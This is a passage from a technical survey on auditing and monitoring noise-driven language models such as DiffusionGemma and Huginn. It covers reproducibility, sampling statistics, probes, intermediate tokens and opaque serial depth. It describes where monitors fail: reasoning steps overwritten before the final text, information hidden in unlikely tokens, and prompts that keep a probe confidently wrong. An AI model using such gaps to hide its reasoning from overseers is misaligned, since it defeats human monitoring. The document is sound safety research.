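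For example, two of the Qwen reasoning model's answers were identical up to a point where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other run, the two words were almost exactly tied at 46.6%, and the model chose "have". The ratio of the first run's probabilities is 1.133, or e^0.125, and 0.125 is the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. A single rounding step in one word's score could therefore account for the switch.

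Once a token flips, the two answers diverge, and longer answers are more likely to contain a flip. If each token has a 0.1% chance of flipping, about 10% of 100-token answers will contain a flip, but so will about 99% of 5,000-token answers. In tests of the same model on MATH500, over 90% of answers diverged at some point when run in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

Users of an online service can't control batch size, which is one of the main causes of variation. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 on Thinking Machines' blog *Connectionism*, traces most of the variation to changing batch sizes. The batch size varies with the server's load (He, quoted in Willison 2025). A new batch size changes the order of additions, and therefore the rounding (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026).

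The remedy He proposes is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), this software slows matrix multiplication by about 20% and doesn't make results match across different chip designs.

Token probabilities can shift without changing the chosen words, a problem that *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examines. Matching text therefore doesn't prove that a replay worked. An auditor who reports activations should publish some of them, with a tolerance, so that others can check their replays against these values.

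The best evidence on reproducibility in models that start from noise comes from image generation. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, gave four diffusion models the same prompt and starting noise, then compared images made alone with images made in a batch. They also tested two models that build an image token by token. Repeating a run with every setting unchanged always reproduced the image exactly.

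Batching changed nearly every image, but by very different amounts. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between images generated alone and in a batch was about 0.999 for FLUX 3 Klein in BF16. HiDream-O1's images were identical in BF16, but their similarity fell to 0.69 in an 8-bit format. The token-by-token models scored between 0.23 and 0.58 on the first ten prompts. Most of the changed images were as good as the ones generated alone, though one scoreboard had correct digits alone and wrong ones in a batch.

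Conde and colleagues hypothesize that a flipped token changes the context for every later token, while a diffusion model updates the whole image at once and may average small errors away. This may not apply to DiffusionGemma, which updates a whole canvas at once but also makes discrete choices at each step.

### How many draws and how many prompts

If a behaviour occurs on a fraction p of draws, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is:

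P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of draws with the behaviour | Chance that 10 draws miss it | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

The last column also gives an upper limit on the behaviour's rate when it never appears. If the behaviour appears in none of 299 independent draws, the auditor can report with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1%. Replaying one seed 299 times counts as a single draw.

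The auditor has to choose the number of draws in advance. Someone who starts a new batch of 299 each time the behaviour appears will eventually get a clean batch, one in which it never appears. At a true rate of 1%, each batch has about a 5% chance of being clean, so 14 batches would probably include at least one clean batch. An auditor who plans to allow one occurrence needs 473 draws to support the same limit.

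All these limits apply only to the prompts the draws came from. One model might misbehave on 1% of draws for every prompt, and another on every draw for 1% of prompts. Running 299 draws on one randomly chosen prompt has a 95% chance of exposing the first model but a 1% chance of exposing the second. Running one draw on each of 299 random prompts has a 95% chance of exposing either.

Using as many prompts as possible therefore gives the best estimate of an overall rate from a fixed number of runs. Repeated draws are still needed to tell the two models apart and to measure how much of the variation comes from the noise.

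*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates why the choice of prompts leaves a score uncertain even when the model's answers never vary. If a model gets 50 of 100 randomly chosen true-or-false questions right, its score on another 100 would typically differ by about 5, so a score of 52 from another model isn't reliable evidence that it is better.

Extra draws help more when the aim is to compare two models on the same questions. Wang found that the variation in answers between runs was usually larger than the variation across questions in the difference between the models. On HumanEval's 164 questions, pairing the models' results by question and averaging over many draws lowered the smallest detectable difference from about 11 points to between 2 and 4.

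### Systems that run many draws and keep one

Some systems start from many noise draws and keep one result, as the Sudoku solvers do when they vote. If 1% of single runs show some behaviour, the chance that at least one of 100 candidates shows it is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The user's risk depends on the selection rule. Users see the behaviour 1% of the time if the rule ignores it, 63% of the time if the rule always prefers it, and almost never if the rule always rejects it. A rule that selects for confidence could favour a harmful answer because the model has higher confidence in compliant answers than in hesitant ones.

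Larger searches make single-run tests even less informative. With 4,096 candidates, the number used for AKOrN, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs has a 34% chance of appearing among them. An auditor could examine 299 single runs and find nothing, yet users might see the behaviour about a third of the time if the rule selects it whenever it appears.

The audit must therefore treat one complete use of the system as one draw. Testing 299 uses with 100 candidates each takes 29,900 runs. Single runs can still help explain why a behaviour occurs, but they don't show how often users encounter it.

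A report also has to state whether an interpretability result describes all candidates or only the winners, because a feature might be active in 20% of candidates and 90% of winners. Rounding can change the winner when two candidates have nearly equal scores, so a replay needs the starting noise and score of every candidate.

Two rules with similar accuracy aren't necessarily interchangeable. Kubo and colleagues tried two other measures of confidence, and accuracy on mazes changed by only about 0.1 percentage points. But equally accurate rules can choose different runs, and a small change in accuracy could hide a large change in some rare behaviour.

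### Choosing a favourable seed

If a proposed circuit works on only 10% of noise draws, a researcher who tries 20 seeds has an 88% chance of finding at least one where it works. If the paper reports only that seed, anyone who reruns it will get the same result. To prevent such selective reporting, researchers can list their seeds before the experiment and report every result.

Fang and colleagues also recommend setting a tolerance for disagreement in advance. With a tolerance of 5%, a result counts as stable if its whole 95% confidence interval is below 5%, unstable if the whole interval is above 5%, and inconclusive otherwise. When they changed the type of chip for the original LLaDA on HumanEval, the results disagreed on 3% of the problems, with an interval from 0.6% to 6.1%. The test was therefore inconclusive, even though 3% is below the tolerance.

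### Pooling different outcomes

An average over runs can also hide the runs that matter most. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request on 90% of draws, and a component has an effect of 0.6 in those runs and none in the 10% where the model complies. The pooled average is 0.54, which looks like good evidence that the component controls refusal, but a safety auditor would want to know that it has no effect when the model complies.

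### Switching the noise off for the audit

Turning off randomness during an audit can make a model look more consistent than it is in use. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four ordinary language models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing tokens, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. Each response was classified as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests got different verdicts across the 20 runs.

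For Llama 3.1 8B, 5.1% of requests got different verdicts across seeds at temperature 0, compared with 23.6% at temperature 1. A single run matched the verdict from many runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Some of the variation at temperature 0 came from the AI judge that classified the answers.

Removing randomness can make a model look less safe. Full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1, though Larsen notes that less coherent answers might explain this. An auditor who tests without randomness therefore can't correct the result by assuming that the real rate is slightly higher.

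### Removing the noise or testing the model as people use it

Fixing the noise helps in finding a mechanism because it allows exact replays and paired comparisons and makes small effects easier to see. More precise arithmetic helps for the same reasons. LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues, stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, which kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4% while using 34% less memory than full FP32. They recommend FP32 for single greedy runs, and several random runs with error bars when computing power allows.

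A developer could also freeze the noise in the product. An audit with the same frozen noise would then test what people use. The product might lose little accuracy, since random starting states showed no consistent benefit in the matched comparison. But freezing rules out voting over many starts, and could make a diffusion model's outputs less varied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues more broadly against deterministic inference, treating variability as central to how these models work.

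Freezing the noise doesn't remove bad outcomes. If a model gives a harmful answer on 5% of draws for each of 1,000 prompts, freezing one draw would leave about 50 prompts that produce a harmful answer every time, unless rounding differences between runs change the output. The average rate stays about the same, but anyone who finds one of those prompts can use it to get a harmful answer repeatedly.

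The most useful plan is to find the mechanism with fixed noise and precise arithmetic, then measure how often it holds in the setting people use. If the product runs in BF16 with fresh noise and changing batch sizes, the measurement should use all three. If the two results differ, any claim about the product's safety should be based on the one from its own setting.

### A model report

A report on a circuit also needs to show how much the result changes with new prompts and different method choices. Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the prompts and reporting how much the resulting circuits overlap and how much their errors vary. In their tests of ordinary models, circuits found on resampled prompts gave a different output from the full model on 44% of inputs on average. They also recommend varying the strength of the corruption and disclosing when a mechanism appears only under particular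 settings.

The example below uses invented results for one attention head in Huginn. Its confidence interval comes from resampling countries rather than runs, because 20 runs for France provide little evidence about Peru.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Head 12 in layer R3 helps carry the country's identity to the last token when Huginn answers "The capital of X is" correctly. |
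| Scope | One set of weights, 32 passes, BF16, greedy choice of the first answer token. |
| Prompts | 150 countries, none of them used to find the head. |
| Draws | 20 new noise draws per country, from seeds listed in advance: 3,000 runs. |
| Outcomes | 2,700 correct answers, with at least one for every country, and 300 wrong answers. |
| Test | Patch the head on every pass with its activation from another country, using paired noise, and measure the drop in the correct answer's probability. |
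| Average effect | 0.48 in correct runs (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.51). |
| Spread | Standard deviation of 0.20 between countries and 0.10 between draws for the same country. |
| Control | Patching from the same country on another draw has an average effect of 0.03. |
| Method check | Replacing the head's activation with its average gives an effect of 0.41. |
| Failures | The effect is below 0.10 in 135 correct runs, 90 of them from six countries whose capitals have similar names. In wrong runs the average effect is 0.07, so the claim excludes them. |
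| Replay | Saved starting states reproduce 30 runs exactly on the same type of chip. On another type, effects differ by up to 0.02. |
| Not tested | Other question wordings, sampled answers, early stopping and retrained models. |

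## Monitoring a model that starts from noise

A *monitor* is a program that checks a model's runs while people use it and flags those that need attention, such as runs where the model helps with a cyberattack. Unlike an audit, which estimates how often a model does something, a monitor has to judge a single run that has already happened, with the particular noise used in that run. Running the prompt again from fresh noise shows only what the model tends to do. Individual runs can differ even when the overall rate is steady, as Huginn's refusals did under added noise.

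### Judging one run with a noisy score

Suppose the monitor uses a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. It gives each run a score, and the monitor flags any run that scores above 0.5. For one prompt, the scores average 0.6 across noise draws, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If they follow a normal distribution, the share of runs that the monitor flags is:

P(score > 0.5) = Φ((0.6 − 0.5)/0.2) = Φ(0.5) ≈ 69%

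Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Averaging the scores of four independent draws halves the standard deviation to 0.1, which raises the share to Φ(1), or about 84%.

Averaging over draws removes error when the monitor has to decide whether the prompt is harmful, because the right verdict is the same on every draw. It can mislead when the monitor has to judge the answer, because the right verdict can change from draw to draw. Suppose the actual run scores 0.9 because the answer explains how to make a weapon, and three fresh runs each score 0.3 because the model refuses. The average is 0.45, so the monitor lets the weapon instructions through.

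A threshold chosen using averaged scores can also fail on single runs. If harmless prompts score 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across runs, a threshold of 0.5 flags 0.13% of four-run averages but 6.7% of single runs. A developer who tested the monitor on averages and then deployed it on single runs would get about 50 times as many false alarms as expected.

Averaging over several steps of the same run avoids these problems, although it helps less because the steps share the same noise. If the scores at any two steps have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four of them raises the flagged share from 69% to about 74%, and the verdict still applies to the run that happened. The developer can also send borderline runs to a more careful monitor. In this example, 34% of runs score between 0.4 and 0.6. If the developer saved the noise, the second monitor can replay those runs and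 examine activations that nobody stored.

### Opaque serial depth

Many monitors for ordinary language models read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. This works best when the model can't do long calculations without writing anything down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define a model's *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest chain of computation between states that people can read.

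To calculate it, they break the network into simple operations that take at most two numbers each and count the operations along the longest path. This count is the number of operations that have to happen one after another, however many others happen in parallel. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because both pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums can be added. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds. Finding the shallowest possible version of a network is usually impractical, so the published figures are upper bounds.

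In an ordinary transformer, the depth of unreadable computation resets at every written token. If a model instead passes unreadable vectors from one step to the next, the depth grows with the number of steps. DiffusionGemma passes both tokens and self-conditioning vectors between its denoising steps, so its depth depends heavily on whether those vectors count as readable.

Engels and colleagues calculated both versions for a context of 256,000 tokens and compared them with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model whose architecture DiffusionGemma adapts.

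| Model | Information between denoising steps | Upper bound on depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | None, since it writes one token at a time | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Unreadable, 48 steps | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The figure of 28.6 is a worst case, because runs usually stop well before step 48. Engels and colleagues estimate that the usual depth is about a third as large, which is still nearly ten times Gemma 4's. The bounds are also loose. Their calculator gives the larger Gemma 4 31B a lower depth than the 26B model, only 13,750, because it counts a sorting operation in the 26B model that only makes that model run faster.

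### Passing only a few likely tokens

Whether 1.1 or 28.6 is the better figure depends on what the self-conditioning vectors contain. DiffusionGemma builds each one by averaging the embeddings of all the tokens in its vocabulary, weighted by their predicted probabilities:

s = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …

If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 and "Lyon" 0.2, the vector is mostly a mixture of the embeddings of those two words. The other tokens share the remaining 0.1, and the pattern of those small weights could carry information that no reader would notice.

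Engels and colleagues removed that pattern. At every position and every step, they kept the probabilities of the most likely tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the vocabulary. They tested the model on programming, maths and science benchmarks. Keeping the top eight tokens was enough to match the original performance, as was keeping every token with a probability of at least 0.03, which is at most 33 tokens per position.

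This is good evidence that the model doesn't rely on a hidden code in the unlikely tokens for these tasks. But the test kept the exact probabilities of the remaining tokens. Changing the probability of "Paris" from 0.70 to 0.62 can leave the list of tokens the same, but it changes the vector that the next denoising step receives. Rounding the probabilities would show whether those differences matter. The benchmark scores are also averages, so a few problems could depend on the discarded information.

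### What the intermediate tokens were

A short list of tokens helps a monitor only if the tokens make sense. To check this, Engels and colleagues generated responses to 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They ran all 48 steps without early stopping, for up to four canvases per response, and sorted each likely token into the first category that fitted:

- It matched the final token at the same position.
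- It matched a final token up to ten positions away.
- It was similar in meaning to the final token at the same position.
- It was similar in meaning to a final token nearby.
- It fitted none of these, and they counted it as uninterpretable.

Among tokens with a probability above 0.03, more than 85% fell into the first four categories even at the earliest steps. So most of the information passed between steps seems to be guesses about the text the model eventually writes. The top eight tokens included many uninterpretable ones, especially late in the run. By then the model often gave nearly all the probability to one token, and the other seven probably meant little, though Engels and colleagues couldn't rule out that they carried hidden reasoning.

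The categories are broad. A token counted as similar if it was among the 50 nearest neighbours of any final token, so with 21 positions, about a thousand tokens could qualify. That is a small part of the vocabulary, but common words and punctuation could often match by chance. Comparing the intermediate tokens with the final text of an unrelated response would show how often this happens.

### Whether readable in practice is enough

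Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counts DiffusionGemma's depth as high. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter rule for which states count as readable. A state counts only if the model learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text or code. Developers must also not have expanded the set of possible outputs beyond that material, or changed the model so that it treats the outputs as another kind of data.

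Under this rule, diffusion models that pass only tokens between steps, such as LLaDA and Dream, have low depth. DiffusionGemma has high depth because it also passes vectors. Sheffield and colleagues think it is worth trying to read those vectors, but doubt that such methods can fully replace a readable chain of thought. They also expect the methods to work less well as models grow.

The disagreement is partly about how the number will be used. Engels and colleagues tested one trained model and found that its vectors are mostly readable. The stricter rule classifies a design before training, so it must allow for what future models with that design might learn. A developer choosing an architecture has good reason to use the stricter figure, while someone monitoring the released DiffusionGemma can rely more on the experiments on its trained weights.

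A low figure under either rule doesn't guarantee a readable explanation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a readable state is only a snapshot of the computation. Even if every token is an English word, a series of diffusion drafts may not set out the reasoning in order the way an ordinary chain of thought often does.

### Comparing monitorability with Gemma 4

*Monitorability* is how well a monitor can infer specified facts about a model's behaviour from what the model writes. Engels and colleagues compared DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 on tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. In some tests, the researchers add a hint to a question and check whether a monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. In others, the model solves a problem that requires a known theorem, and the monitor looks for that theorem in the model's reasoning.

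The score is the *g-mean²*, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as the product of two rates:

g-mean² = (share of positive cases flagged) × (share of negative cases not flagged)

A monitor that catches 90% of positive cases and correctly passes 80% of negative ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags each case with 50% probability scores 0.25.

The two models scored similarly when the monitor read both the chain of thought and the answer, even though DiffusionGemma's reasoning was shorter, which usually makes monitoring harder. But only six of the twelve datasets allowed a comparison. On five of the others, at least one model hardly responded to the change in the prompt. The remaining dataset tested whether a model would falsely claim to have completed a task after the researchers had removed the chart it needed, and DiffusionGemma never made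 that claim. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how easily a monitor would catch DiffusionGemma misbehaving.

The responses also covered many canvases, and over a long response DiffusionGemma works much like an ordinary model that writes in large blocks. Reasoning that fits within a single canvas could be harder to monitor, but Engels and colleagues didn't test that separately.

Noise can distort these scores if researchers calculate them from the same runs they used to choose the questions. Suppose a model gives a certain answer to each question half the time, with or without a hint. With 30 runs in each condition, the difference between the two rates has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. A researcher who keeps only the questions with a positive difference will see an average effect of about 10 points, even though the hint has no effect. *Beam Model Technical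 Report* (2026) describes how to avoid this by choosing the questions with one set of responses and calculating the score with another.

### Reasoning that the final text doesn't show

The two models may reason differently even though their scores are similar. Engels and colleagues also followed individual DiffusionGemma runs step by step and found several patterns that an ordinary model can't produce, because it can't change a token after writing it.

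In one run, the model had to answer the question "How many square numbers are there between 400 and 800?" and give its answer before its reasoning. At step 4, the leading answer was 9, which would be right if 400 itself counted. Over the next three steps, the model filled in the reasoning, including the square roots of the two limits, and changed the answer to 8. Because the answer comes first in the final text, a reader could easily mistake the reasoning for a justification added afterwards, when it helped to correct the answer.

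In other runs, the model settled on an early answer before finishing its reasoning and didn't correct it, particularly when changing the answer would have required moving all the words after it. Engels and colleagues suggest that the model can correct itself only while it is still uncertain about the answer.

The same run also held two drafts at once. At step 3, the model gave roughly equal probability to a sentence with a one-digit answer and to one with a two-digit answer, most likely 12. The extra digit moved every later word by one position, so both versions were visible in the predictions. By step 4, the model had settled on the one-digit version. The position of a single word can be uncertain in a similar way. When the model wrote a description of a function that checks brackets, "bracket" was likely at many neighbouring positions before its position became fixed.

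So far, these competing drafts have differed more in spacing than in meaning. Engels and colleagues looked for runs in which the model held two sentences with quite different meanings at once, but found no convincing case. If later models do this, a monitor could see the likely words at each position but might struggle to tell which draft each word belonged to.

The most important example for monitoring involves a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci sequence. DiffusionGemma was prompted to replace the last digit of any number ending in 3 with the word "Gold". In the sequence 5, 8, 13, 21, for instance, 13 becomes "1Gold", but the model needs the original number to calculate 8 + 13 = 21. In some runs, the model first wrote the 3, filled in the later terms, and then replaced the 3 with "Gold".

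A monitor that reads only the final text misses the 3. Here it could work out what happened because the prompt contains the replacement rule. But if a model used an intermediate word for its own reasoning and then overwrote it, the monitor would have no such clue, and the final text could look complete despite missing a necessary step.

Engels and colleagues describe the 3 as causally necessary. The order of events supports this, but a direct test would be to prevent the model from using the 3 in its intermediate states, keep all the random numbers fixed, and check whether the later terms become wrong. They also don't report how often any of these patterns occur. The same prompt could lead to a different pattern with a new noise draw.

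The results may also depend on how Google DeepMind trained this model. Its self-conditioning vectors are built from token embeddings, which makes them easier to read. Engels and colleagues warn that training later models heavily on whether their final answers are correct, or changing their architecture, could make their intermediate states harder to read.

### The order in which tokens settle

Recording when each token settles requires much less data than recording every prediction. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) measured settling in DiffusionGemma by recording the step at which the sampler first accepted a token at each position. The study used 20 prompts for each of six kinds of task, with five seeds per prompt, for 600 runs.

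They measured the order with Kendall's tau, which compares pairs of tokens. Tau is 1 if the model always accepts the token on the left first, and 0 if position makes no difference. It averaged between 0.43 and 0.60 for maths, code, facts and open-ended questions, but −0.04 for JSON, a structured data format. DiffusionGemma therefore has a moderate tendency to write from left to right, except when the format fixes the structure in advance. The sampler often accepted many tokens at once, about 25 per step on the maths problems, and a log of this kind can't show their order within a step.

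The calculation has to exclude end-of-text markers. With them included, tau was about −0.9, as if the model wrote backwards, because DiffusionGemma often fills the unused end of the canvas first. Engels and colleagues saw the same thing when they asked for a two-sentence explanation of photosynthesis. After a single step, the model predicted with near certainty that everything beyond position 55 would be empty, and the finished text was 50 tokens long.

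The sampler can withdraw a token after accepting it. This happened 4,524 times across the 600 runs, and only 220 runs had no withdrawals. A monitor that records only the first acceptance would miss these revisions, including those in which 9 becomes 8.

This is one of the few studies of DiffusionGemma that repeated the same prompts with new noise. The average tau for each kind of task had a standard deviation of only 0.014 to 0.050 across the five seeds. But each average covers 20 prompts, which hides much of the variation between individual runs. If the runs vary independently, the standard deviation for a single prompt would be about 4.5 times as large, or roughly 0.06 to 0.22. The order may therefore differ quite a lot from one run to the next, even though the general tendency is stable.

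A monitor might also use the model's confidence at the point where the model accepts each token. On maths problems, Asaria and colleagues found that all the answers in the most confident third of runs were correct, compared with 62% in the least confident third. On factual questions, confidence didn't predict correctness, though only 9 answers were wrong. A confidence threshold that works for maths could therefore fail on factual questions.

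### When the answer comes before its reasoning

In masked diffusion models, the order in which tokens become permanent can show that the printed reasoning came too late to produce the answer. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) recorded this order in *Answer First, Reason Later*. On competition maths problems with a 512-token canvas, LLaDA-8B fixed its answer before the typical reasoning token in 73.9% of responses. The answer usually became permanent 23% of the way through the run, and the typical reasoning token at 50%.

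The pattern depended on the model and canvas length. In LLaDA-8B, most of the reasoning came after the answer when the canvas was short, but only about 2% did with 1,024 tokens. In Dream-7B, that share was 1–2% at every length. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, in which masked diffusion models settled the reasoning before the answer even when the prompt asked for the answer first. A monitor therefore has to check the order in each run's log.

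The log records when tokens became permanent, which can be later than when the model computed them. An answer can be the leading prediction for many steps before the sampler accepts it. If the reasoning became permanent after the answer, that is good evidence that the printed explanation didn't produce the answer as written, but finding the reasoning first doesn't prove that the answer came from it.

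Developers can also restrict the order in which the sampler fixes tokens. Yeom and colleagues allowed it to fix tokens only within 16 positions of the first gap, which made LLaDA write nearly all its reasoning before its answer. The restriction also raised accuracy on the 512-token canvas by 8.1 percentage points. For this model, making the text easier to monitor may not reduce accuracy, though the restriction could shrink diffusion's speed advantage with samplers that fix many tokens at once.

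### Probing the internal states

A probe can use information that never appears as a likely token. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *D^2-Monitor*, trained probes on four masked diffusion models from the LLaDA family. At each denoising step s, they averaged the activations over all positions and calculated the signed distance dₛ from the probe's decision boundary. They then counted the steps on which the probe was nearly undecided:

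n = number of steps with |dₛ| < τ

Here τ is a small margin. The more undecided steps a run had, the more often the simple probe was wrong. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 30 points lower for runs with the most undecided steps than for runs with none. The monitor sends runs with many undecided steps to a larger probe, which examines only the part of the run where those steps occurred.

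This improved on using the last step alone. On a dataset with many adversarial prompts, the better version of the full monitor had an F1 score of 89.1 for LLaDA-8B-Base, compared with 83.7 for the last-step probe. The monitor used fewer than a million parameters on average. Llama Guard, a language model with a billion parameters that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned for the same task, scored 89.9.

The small monitor did less well on unfamiliar data. When trained on one dataset and tested on another, it scored 72 to 75 on real user conversations, while Llama Guard scored 80. An attacker could also look for prompts that keep the smaller probe confidently wrong, so that the larger probe never examines the run.

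The labels in these datasets depend only on whether the prompt is harmful, so a run in which the model refuses a harmful request has the same label as one in which it complies. A probe trained on these labels can detect dangerous requests, but it can't be relied on to identify which noise draws led to a dangerous answer. That would require training on labelled outputs, with several noise draws per prompt so that the probe can't rely on the prompt alone.

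### What a recurrent-depth model leaves to read

Huginn carries only its internal state from one pass to the next, not draft tokens. According to Olszowiec and colleagues, a researcher can record the internal state, the attention weights and the scores for the next token on every pass, as well as the value of the gate that controls when to stop, in models that have one.

Huginn's next-token scores are the closest equivalent to DiffusionGemma's intermediate tokens. DiffusionGemma turns its predictions into the vectors it passes on, so the likely tokens describe much of what the next step receives. Huginn instead passes on its whole state, and decoding that state shows only what the model would write if it stopped there. The lens studies of Huginn found early answers much more easily than intermediate results. Nobody appears to have repeated the bottleneck test on Huginn by replacing its state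 with a few likely tokens, and the model might well stop working if they did.

The stricter depth measure multiplies a looped model's depth by the number of loops. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the width of the state, S the number of tokens in the context, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 32 passes, or 132 layers, and a context of 4,096 tokens, Huginn has a depth of about 10,700. That is within the range of ordinary open models, none of which exceeds 17,000. With 64 passes it would be about 21,000. At its usual setting, the difficulty with Huginn is less that it can reason for unusually long without writing than that its states are hard to read.

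Recording one state per pass takes about 338 kilobytes of storage per token at 32 passes, or 338 megabytes for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Storing only the eight most likely tokens on each pass would take less than 2 megabytes for the whole answer. But finding those tokens would mean running Huginn's two final layers after every pass, instead of only the last, which would add 62 layers of computation to the normal 132. Olszowiec and colleagues also had to run prompts one at a time, partly because of how some of the models store information about earlier tokens, and that would probably be impractical for a busy service.

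Huginn can still write out its reasoning one token at a time, which gives a monitor a chain of thought to read. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) measures how often a monitor can tell from that text why a looped model gave its answer. In one kind of test, the researchers change the prompt in a way that makes the model succeed more often. If the change accounts for 40% of the successes and the monitor attributes 30% of the successes to the change, the score is 30/40, or 0.75. The score is calculated over many runs, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the monitor is right about any particular run.

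### Choosing what the monitor reads

The table compares the three main choices. The token counts are for one DiffusionGemma canvas with 12 denoising steps.

| What the monitor reads | Cost | Cases it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final text | 256 tokens | Words that the model used and then replaced; answers fixed before their reasoning |
| Intermediate tokens | Up to 24,576 tokens, if it reads the top eight at every position and step | Information in exact probabilities or unlikely tokens; drafts that are hard to piece together |
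| Internal states | Little computation for a small probe, but a lot of storage if the states are kept | Behaviour unlike the probe's training examples; harmful answers, if the labels describe only prompts |

The final text is the natural place to start, since it takes little compute to read and shows what the user received. For DiffusionGemma, intermediate tokens are worth adding because they are mostly readable and can show steps that later disappear. Engels and colleagues didn't test whether these tokens improve a monitor's verdicts, and warn that the longer input would make monitoring take more compute. Listing only the tokens that changed since the previous step would shorten the input considerably. For Huginn, a probe is the more practical addition because there are no drafts to read.

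A developer can limit the cost of monitoring by reading the intermediate tokens only for suspicious runs. If reading them costs 96 times as much as reading the final text, doing so for 5% of runs makes monitoring about six times as expensive as reading the final text alone, compared with 97 times if it is done for every run. But runs whose final text hides something are the least likely to look suspicious, so it would help to also read the intermediate tokens for a random 1% of all runs. This sample would miss nearly every individual case, but if a hidden behaviour occurred in 500 runs, there would be a 99% chance that the sample included at least one of them.
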